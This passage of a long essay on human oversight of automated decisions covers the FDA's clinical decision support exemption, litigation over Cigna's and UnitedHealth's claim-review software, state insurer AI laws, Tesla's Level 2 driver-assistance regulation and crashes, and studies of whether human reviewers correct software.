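Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion works. The first is software that reads the record of a patient with end-stage kidney disease, including laboratory results, and lists treatment options from clinical practice guidelines. The doctor can see which guidelines the software applied, how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and whether any expected information was missing. The FDA does not consider this software a device.

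The other product reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and publishes summary figures on its performance. The FDA regards it as a device for three reasons:

- The maker does not adequately disclose which information from the record the software considers.
- The doctor cannot tell how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or whether the maker tested the software on separate cases.
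- Nothing indicates which variables most influenced the recommendations.

Both products read records rather than images, offer several options and leave the doctor time to think. The FDA's only objection to the mammography software is inadequate disclosure, so the maker might take it out of regulation by explaining it better, without making it more accurate. Software that often applied the wrong part of a guideline could still qualify if it displayed the match, because the exemption relies on the doctor to notice the mistake.

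The FDA makes the same distinction between two programs that rank drugs by the results of clinical studies. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. In the table, the 2022 wording comes from a transcript by Innolitics, a consultancy, and most of the comparison comes from *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a blog post by two lawyers.

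| Feature | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends a single option | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Software that gives a risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA lists some risk scores among the products it does not intend to regulate |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
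| Automation bias | Mainly a reason why some software fails the third criterion | A reason why some software fails the fourth |

In 2022 the FDA reasoned that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it than a doctor who has to choose from a list. Critics thought this added conditions to the statute, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports their complaint that the conditions held back new products. A letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024) asked the FDA what evidence it had reviewed on automation bias and whether any reports showed harm to patients. The question was fair, because the only source the FDA cited on automation bias was an aeronautics conference paper from 2004. Researchers have since run experiments on clinicians who use AI.

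Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's 2026 updates changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, but Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without public comment. The treatment of risk scores supports the second view. The FDA will now leave alone software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the maker still needs authorisation if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said which periods between those two are acceptable.

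They also note that the FDA could have read the third criterion more generously but instead chose not to enforce it. A maker gets the same result today, but the FDA can start enforcing it without asking Congress.

The revision makes the doctor's review more important. In 2022, the FDA treated software that gave a single answer or a risk score as a device, regardless of what a doctor could check. In 2026, some of that software can reach patients without FDA review if a doctor can examine its basis, and the maker may explain that basis in less detail. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

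### Whether a doctor can check a neural network

When software bases a recommendation on a guideline, a doctor can compare the two. A neural network instead computes its recommendation from a patient's data, using a very large number of weights that it learned from earlier cases, and a doctor would learn nothing from a printout of the weights. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) has a section on whether such software can produce explanations that a doctor can understand.

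The FDA counts the evidence for the software as part of the basis for a recommendation. It wants the same plain-language background however complex the software is, even if its workings are a trade secret. It lists machine learning among the methods a maker might describe, so a neural network can qualify in principle. A doctor would then judge the software much like a drug whose mechanism is poorly understood, by looking at the trials and asking whether the participants resembled the patient.

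If a network gave the right recommendation in 92 of every 100 test cases, a doctor has good reason to trust it in general, but that record doesn't help the doctor work out whether its recommendation for a particular patient is wrong. A doctor who follows the software because of its record also comes close to relying primarily on it, which the statute says must not be the intention.

Another answer is to show which facts about the patient influenced the result most. The FDA's criticism of the mammography software suggests that the agency values this. A doctor who sees that the software relied on a family history of cancer can discard its advice if the patient has none. But for a complex neural network, the list of facts usually comes from a second calculation that simplifies how the network works, and a doctor may find the list convincing even when the recommendation is wrong.

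A third answer is to check the recommendation and ignore how the software reached it. For example, a program could use a neural network to search the medical literature, then show the doctor the passage that supports its advice. The doctor can judge the advice against the passage. This works only if published evidence supports the recommendation, which rules out advice based on a pattern that a network has found but nobody has published.

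The exemption is therefore easiest to obtain for software that gives doctors information they could have looked up, and hardest for software that might give them something new. It is reasonable for doctors to check the advice when they can and for the FDA to examine the product when they cannot. But the exemption does not ensure that doctors check the advice, whereas the FDA can insist on its own review. Exempt software can still be subject to other law, including a federal rule on discrimination through patient care decision tools.

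### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Health insurers refuse some claims because they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor has to review the claim before the insurer can refuse it for that reason.

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled this step. Its system, called PxDx, compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. If the combination was not on Cigna's list of accepted ones, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

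At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, about two and a half hours per working day for all the doctors together. Reading each file for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours. The figure is an average, so some cases may have taken longer, but the doctors could have examined only a small fraction of the files in that time.

Cigna disputes that PxDx is a way of denying care. According to The Hospitalist, the company says it uses the technology to verify the codes on claims. Cigna has also said that the system covers common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to doctors, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the check takes place after treatment. A check made after treatment cannot prevent that treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied can still be billed for it.

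A better defence would be that Cigna's doctors did exercise judgement, but earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justify which procedures. Insurers have to set such general policies, but a policy cannot take account of a patient with an unusual history. A rule that a doctor must review refusals presumably exists for such patients. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Cigna doctor was a gate, because no refusal went out until the doctor clicked to approve it, but the doctor could not have known anything about the patient.

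Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired a House committee that oversees health care, wrote to Cigna in May 2023. According to ProPublica, she cited figures showing that about 80% of challenged denials were overturned for a different type of decision, requests for approval before treatment. She suggested that PxDx might be producing similar errors. The comparison is weak evidence because patients tend to challenge a denial when they have a strong case.

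Two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. They say it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, including legal claims based on plan documents that give the decision on medical necessity to a medical director. The court has not found that Cigna wrongly denied any particular insurance claim.

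ProPublica described PxDx as a list of accepted combinations, which people wrote. It would probably fall outside the EU's definition of an AI system, but a rule that a doctor must review each refusal applies whatever software the insurer uses.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that its subsidiary naviHealth uses to predict how long each patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on similar past patients. The patients in the case have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Some of them need weeks of care in such a facility after a hospital stay.

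The families and patients who sued in November 2023 allege that the company stopped paying based on these estimates rather than doctors' decisions. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports their claims that some of them had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care, and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the software's projections. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) quotes their claim that UnitedHealth knew the model had "a 90% error rate".

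No court has found that rate to be correct. The complaint calculates it from appealed denials that were reversed, not from all denials, and says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which reveals little about the other 9,980. Few appeals could mean that most denials were right, or that most patients were too ill to contest them.

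UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the company says, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. It says the coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.

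Even on this account, the software could affect the result. Suppose it estimates a stay of 14 days for one patient and 25 for another, and a coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly. On day 14 the first patient's case may go to a doctor who has seen neither estimate and who may refuse further payment, while nobody yet asks whether the second patient still needs care. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule, so evidence about how freely they do so could matter a great deal.

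#### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's documents told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group (2025) asked him to reconsider, arguing that federal officials also regulate those documents and that lawsuits under state law would undermine a uniform national scheme. He refused in June but limited the case to the terms of the documents.

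In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommend care, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth may withhold the program's source code, its data and the medical guidelines behind it, so the evidence will mainly concern how people used the software.

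The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegations but does not prove them, because naviHealth brought new staff and procedures along with the software. The magistrate judge left the central question, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later in the case.

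On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The patients had objected that the company raised it more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). As of 18 September, Georgetown Law's list of filings showed no ruling on the merits or on whether the patients can sue as a class.

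### The Medicare Advantage rule on algorithms

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule on these plans in April 2023 that has applied to coverage since January 2024. An insurer must decide whether care is medically necessary based on Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's own medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

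The rule does not single out AI, but CMS issued guidance in February 2024 on how it applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to assist a decision, but must ensure that the software complies. CMS gave an example that closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict. Software may predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but the insurer may not end payment based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. CMS later proposed specific rules for AI in these plans, but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

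This guidance requires more than a signature, because it specifies the facts the reviewer must rely on. An insurer breaks the rule if a doctor signs a refusal on day 14 because the estimate was 14 days.

The patients suing UnitedHealth can make little direct use of the rule. Their claims concern denials between 2022 and March 2024, mostly before the rule applied, and the judge limited the case to the insurance documents. CMS is mainly responsible for enforcing the rule.

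### California's SB 1120 and later state laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether treatment is medically necessary. Because the wording includes other software tools, an insurer would gain nothing by arguing that a system like PxDx is too simple to count as AI.

The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual and may not base its conclusion solely on group data. Regulators may inspect it.

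A doctor who refused claims in 1.2 seconds without opening the file could not meet these conditions. It is harder to judge a doctor who opens the file with the software's recommendation already on the screen, reads for three minutes and agrees. The statute lists what the doctor must consider but doesn't limit how much weight the doctor may give the software. It also lets insurers approve treatment automatically, which makes sense because patients rarely need protection from an approval.

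SB 1120 covers only some patients, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans and for the many employer plans in which the employer pays the claims itself.

Other states have since passed similar laws with different wording:

- Nebraska does not allow AI to be the sole basis for refusing care as unnecessary. An insurer could argue, as under the GDPR's "solely", that any doctor's signature satisfies this.
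- Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That covers advice from a colleague as well as from software.
- Texas forbids the use of an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", though insurers may use one for administration and to detect fraud. On a strict reading, a doctor who gave any weight to a score might break this rule. On a looser one, the doctor makes the whole decision and the score is only information.

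### Being able to check and having to check

The FDA's exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the software's advice, while the rules for insurers depend on whether a clinician actually reviewed the case. Suppose software reads the record of a woman recovering from a broken hip and recommends therapy at home instead of more time in a nursing facility. If it shows her doctor the guideline behind the advice, its maker can sell it without FDA review, even if the doctor never opens the explanation. If her insurer in California uses the same recommendation to stop paying for the facility, a clinician has to consider her history and circumstances, however well the software explains its advice.

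There are good reasons to trust the treating doctor more than the insurer's doctor. The treating doctor has met the patient, has no stake in the software and answers to her if the treatment fails. The insurer's doctor usually knows her only from a file and works for the company that saves money when a claim is denied. But the treating doctor can be just as hurried, and automation bias doesn't require a financial motive.

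The two arrangements also leave different evidence. ProPublica could calculate that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case because Cigna had recorded their refusals, and the court in Minnesota can order UnitedHealth to produce its training materials. The exemption for clinical software does not require makers or hospitals to record how long doctors spend on the explanations. If doctors began to accept an exempt program's advice that quickly, the FDA would have no routine way of finding out.

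## Driver assistance: Tesla and the rules for automated vehicles

A driver using driver-assistance software must watch the road for the whole journey. California's rules therefore treat a car with such software as an ordinary car, even if it can steer, accelerate and brake by itself. Its maker needs none of the permits that the state requires for automated vehicles, and the driver remains responsible for the driving.

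Tesla's cars are the best-known example of driver assistance. The company's Autopilot software keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) can also follow a route, change lanes and park, but the driver has to supervise it.

### Who is driving at each level

Regulators classify these systems by the levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. This standard is separate from ISO/IEC's general scale of automation. The table draws on *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

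| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within limited areas | Rides |
| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

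The legal line usually falls between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education handout, explains that people using a Level 2 feature are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they aren't steering. At Level 3 they are not driving, even if they are sitting in the driver's seat.

The "dynamic driving task" in J3016 includes steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what is there, but not choosing the destination. A Level 2 system that does all the steering and braking therefore performs only part of the task, because the person must still watch the road. SAE has thus settled what the task includes, which is the question Crootof and colleagues raised with their elevator example.

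A feature's level depends on how its maker designed it, not on how well the car drives. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines a person's role by what the system is designed to have them do. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and a Level 2 feature that covers 500 miles without a mistake is still Level 2. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* found that a feature can't be classified correctly without the maker's description of how to use it. Two identical cars could therefore have different levels if their makers gave drivers different instructions, much as one drone can fall into several of the Pentagon's weapons classes.

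### California's definition and Tesla's letters

California Vehicle Code § 38750 defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The words "or monitoring" exclude Level 2 systems, because their drivers have to monitor them. The current text also refers to Levels 3, 4 and 5 of J3016.

In late 2020 Tesla was testing a version of FSD for city streets with some customers, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, asked about it. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla replied that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. In December it added that FSD would still be a Level 2 feature after its full release, because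 it expected no change that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system", as quoted by The Deep Dive.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was more optimistic in public. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) describes a DMV memo about a March 2021 meeting at which Tesla could not say whether FSD would reach Level 5 by the end of that year. The DMV wrote to Tesla the following month, encouraging it to communicate clearly.

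The California DMV widened its definition of an autonomous vehicle on 28 April 2026. Under its *Order to Adopt*, a vehicle can count as autonomous if its maker designed it "with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. To classify a vehicle, the department may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, so a maker's letter is no longer necessarily decisive. The DMV does not appear to have used the new wording against Tesla's FSD.

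### Duties on each side of the line

| | Level 3–5 vehicle in California | Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| State permits | Needed for testing and for deployment | Not needed |
| Person at the wheel during testing | A trained test driver | Any licensed customer |
| Evidence before driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver (for cars), and a safety case | None |
| Regular reports to the DMV | Crashes, system failures, stranded vehicles and miles travelled | None |
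| Crash reports to NHTSA | Required | Required |

The second row is the strangest. A company that tests a Level 4 car needs a permit even if a trained employee sits at the wheel, because under the DMV's rules a person monitoring the car doesn't change its status as an autonomous vehicle. Tesla's customers do similar work when they watch the road and correct FSD, but their cars need no permit because of that supervision.

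Until 2026, companies with testing permits also had to report disengagements, the occasions when the software could not keep driving or the test driver had to take over for safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency dropped these reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. A company with cautious drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

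The change has a drawback, because disengagement reports were a rare public record of how often people corrected software. If a test driver brakes because the software misjudged a cyclist, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out of its report.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, covers Level 2 systems as well as automated ones, so a maker can't avoid it by requiring the driver to supervise. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, companies must report a crash if the technology was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software switched off just before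 it.

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the amendment kept the order's structure but significantly eased some reporting duties. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had planned to make it permanent. Reports on Tesla crashes were still appearing that autumn.

NHTSA uses the data to look for patterns that may indicate a defect. The data can't show which system is safest because they include crashes but not miles driven. Suppose one system has 40 reported crashes over 4 billion miles and another has 10 over 100 million. The second has fewer crashes but ten times as many per mile. California now collects mileage for autonomous vehicles, but its rules don't cover Level 2 cars.

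A report that the software was on also doesn't show that it caused the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot.

NHTSA says that in some of the records, companies reported Level 2 systems as automated ones or vice versa, and it is working with them to correct this. Other details are redacted. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted files. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described the same problem with a crash that killed a man.

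### Investigations and the marketing case

Crash reports prompted NHTSA to investigate how FSD handles sun glare, fog and similar conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the agency's findings from October 2024 to March 2026. FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla had added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

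NHTSA counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of them. NHTSA also believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of limits in its data. In March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

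That was one of three federal investigations into FSD at the time. Another, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. The Chinese news agency article *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (Xinhua, 2025) gives initial figures of 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

California's DMV took action against Tesla over its advertising. Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which, taken literally, is a design well above Level 2. The DMV maintained that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, which made the advertising misleading and also explains why Tesla needed no permits for them.

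In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that Tesla had broken state law. An administrative judge had proposed suspending the company's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV gave it 60 days to stop using the term "Autopilot". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had dropped the term from its marketing in the state (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

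Customers who sued over similar claims have had less success. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court broke up their class action in October 2026 because they could not prove they had all seen the same statement.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

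In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal (2026). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, mentioned in the pretrial ruling, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to have been staged.

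In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument is incomplete, because punitive damages depend on what Tesla did, not only on its share of the blame. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Their concern is reasonable if a jury can decide afterwards which safeguards a car should have had.

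These groups filed their briefs in July 2026, while the appeal was pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also sided with Tesla, and that a state bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers died in committee in March.

### The moral crumple zone

Drivers in such cases risk becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and its maker, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

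The low-visibility crashes fit this idea well. At 60 mph a car travels 88 feet per second, so a driver warned one second before impact has a duty to take over but almost no chance of doing so. Tesla can answer that the driver should have been watching all along and might have seen the car ahead without a warning. Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road at all times, which is why the blame starts with the driver.

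The Benavides case fits less well. McGee had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and he chose to look for his phone. The jury put most of the blame on him but awarded punitive damages against Tesla. Blaming the driver in the Texas crash did not unfairly protect anyone, because the driver had overridden the software.

Courts can therefore move some blame back to the maker, but slowly. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Electrek says it matters largely because the jury saw internal Tesla evidence. A driver who accepts a traffic fine or an insurer's decision will rarely get such evidence.

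### The case for the Level 2 line

The line's best feature is that ordinary drivers can understand it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* reduces it to one rule, that people who are expected to pay attention are still driving. If the level depended on performance instead, an owner whose car had driven well for a month might think it had reached a higher level and stop watching it, even though the manufacturer had never promised that it could drive unsupervised.

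The line also means that widely used safety features that count as driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, don't need permits. Requiring 50,000 test miles with trained drivers for each of them could delay products that prevent crashes. Makers of Level 2 systems still face crash reporting requirements, defect investigations, advertising law and lawsuits.

These arguments are strong for simple features but weaker for FSD, which does so much of the driving that its customers resemble untrained test drivers. The other controls also mostly take effect after a crash or a misleading advertisement, whereas a permit is required beforehand. California's "designed with the goal" wording is a sensible response because it keeps the distinction between driver assistance and automated driving but gives the DMV grounds to question how a maker classifies its product.

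### People who help driverless cars remotely

Tesla also runs driverless vehicles. In September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). Nobody inside the car can supervise it as a Level 2 driver does, but remote staff can still help driverless fleets.

California's new rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or performs some other part of the driving task in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't manage. For example, if a car stops at a blocked lane and requests help, an employee who steers it around the obstacle is driving, but one who tells it to go around on the left is assisting, because the software still works out how to do it.

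The DMV took both definitions from J3016 after companies complained that its earlier drafts didn't match industry practice. Companies that use remote staff must still follow the permit rules, and they take on extra duties. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules set licensing and training standards for both jobs. For driverless vehicles, the company's safety case must describe when the car calls for help, what the assistant can see, how quickly assistants respond and how long signals take to travel between the car and the assistant. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also follow separate rules from the state's utilities commission, which the DMV's rules leave unchanged.

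Companies must also report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. A stop doesn't meet the definition of a reportable incident if a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again, so the reports will show how often remote help failed but not how often the cars needed it.

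## Whether human reviewers correct the software

A law that exempts a firm from its duties because an employee reviews the software's output protects people only if the employee corrects the software's mistakes. Drafters have mostly assumed that employees do. Researchers have tested this assumption by counting how often staff overrule software at work, and by running experiments in which the researchers know the right answers.

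### Overrides in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and chose answers to 16 questions from fixed lists, and the program took eight more answers from existing records. It then calculated a score and proposed a profile, which the counsellor could overrule. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to most kinds of help.

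Counsellors changed the software's profile of a person in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how and had been willing to. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 people and, at that rate, would have changed one or two of their profiles.

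Working conditions discouraged counsellors from overruling the program. A counsellor who did so had to type a justification, and the screen displayed a warning that the system recorded every change. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

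This looks like rubber-stamping, but a low correction rate doesn't prove it, since the program may usually have been right. It is hard to know how often it was right, because the ministry set the scoring to put fixed shares of people in each profile and didn't test it against their real chances of finding work.

The rate also leaves out what counsellors did before the program calculated anything. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people without an address. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score. The override figures therefore understate counsellors' influence, which didn't always benefit the person being profiled. That person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile.

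A high override rate isn't strong evidence that reviewers correct the software either. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. One reviewer overrules it 20 times and is right each time, which leaves 30 mistakes. Another overrules it 100 times, correcting the same 20 mistakes but making 80 correct results wrong, which leaves 110. The second reviewer looks more independent but leaves more mistakes than the software made alone. Something similar may happen in hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average.

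### Teams compared with the better partner

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can count both the mistakes reviewers correct and the ones they add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, software alone and the two together.

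The table gives their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which makes tasks with different scoring comparable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A negative number means the team did worse.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the software | +0.46 |
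| The same, where the software was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

In the terms used for chess, the average team had augmentation but no synergy. One of the experiments shows how much depends on the person. It used the same screen layout for several tasks, and in two of them the software was 73% accurate. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and reached 69% with the software, so they would have done better to leave the job to the software. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and reached 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the software is wrong.

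These results are out of date as a measure of software's accuracy, because models have improved enormously since mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, that improvement moves more tasks into the row where adding a person made results worse. The averages also do not show who is harmed by the remaining mistakes, which matters a great deal in discrimination law.

### Reviewing biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a three-step experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

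1. Several hundred other people, the "applicants", did sums against the clock and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back.
2. The researchers trained software to predict how well each applicant had done. One version took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" version ignored both.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one version or with none. They earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

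The researchers told the professionals which version of the software they had, and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both versions to the same extent. They somewhat favoured women without advice, no longer did so with the fair version, and favoured men with the discriminatory version.

The professionals followed the advice only loosely, so this was not straightforward automation bias. Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, so their decisions lost much of the software's accuracy and still reflected some of its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness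 and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule software.

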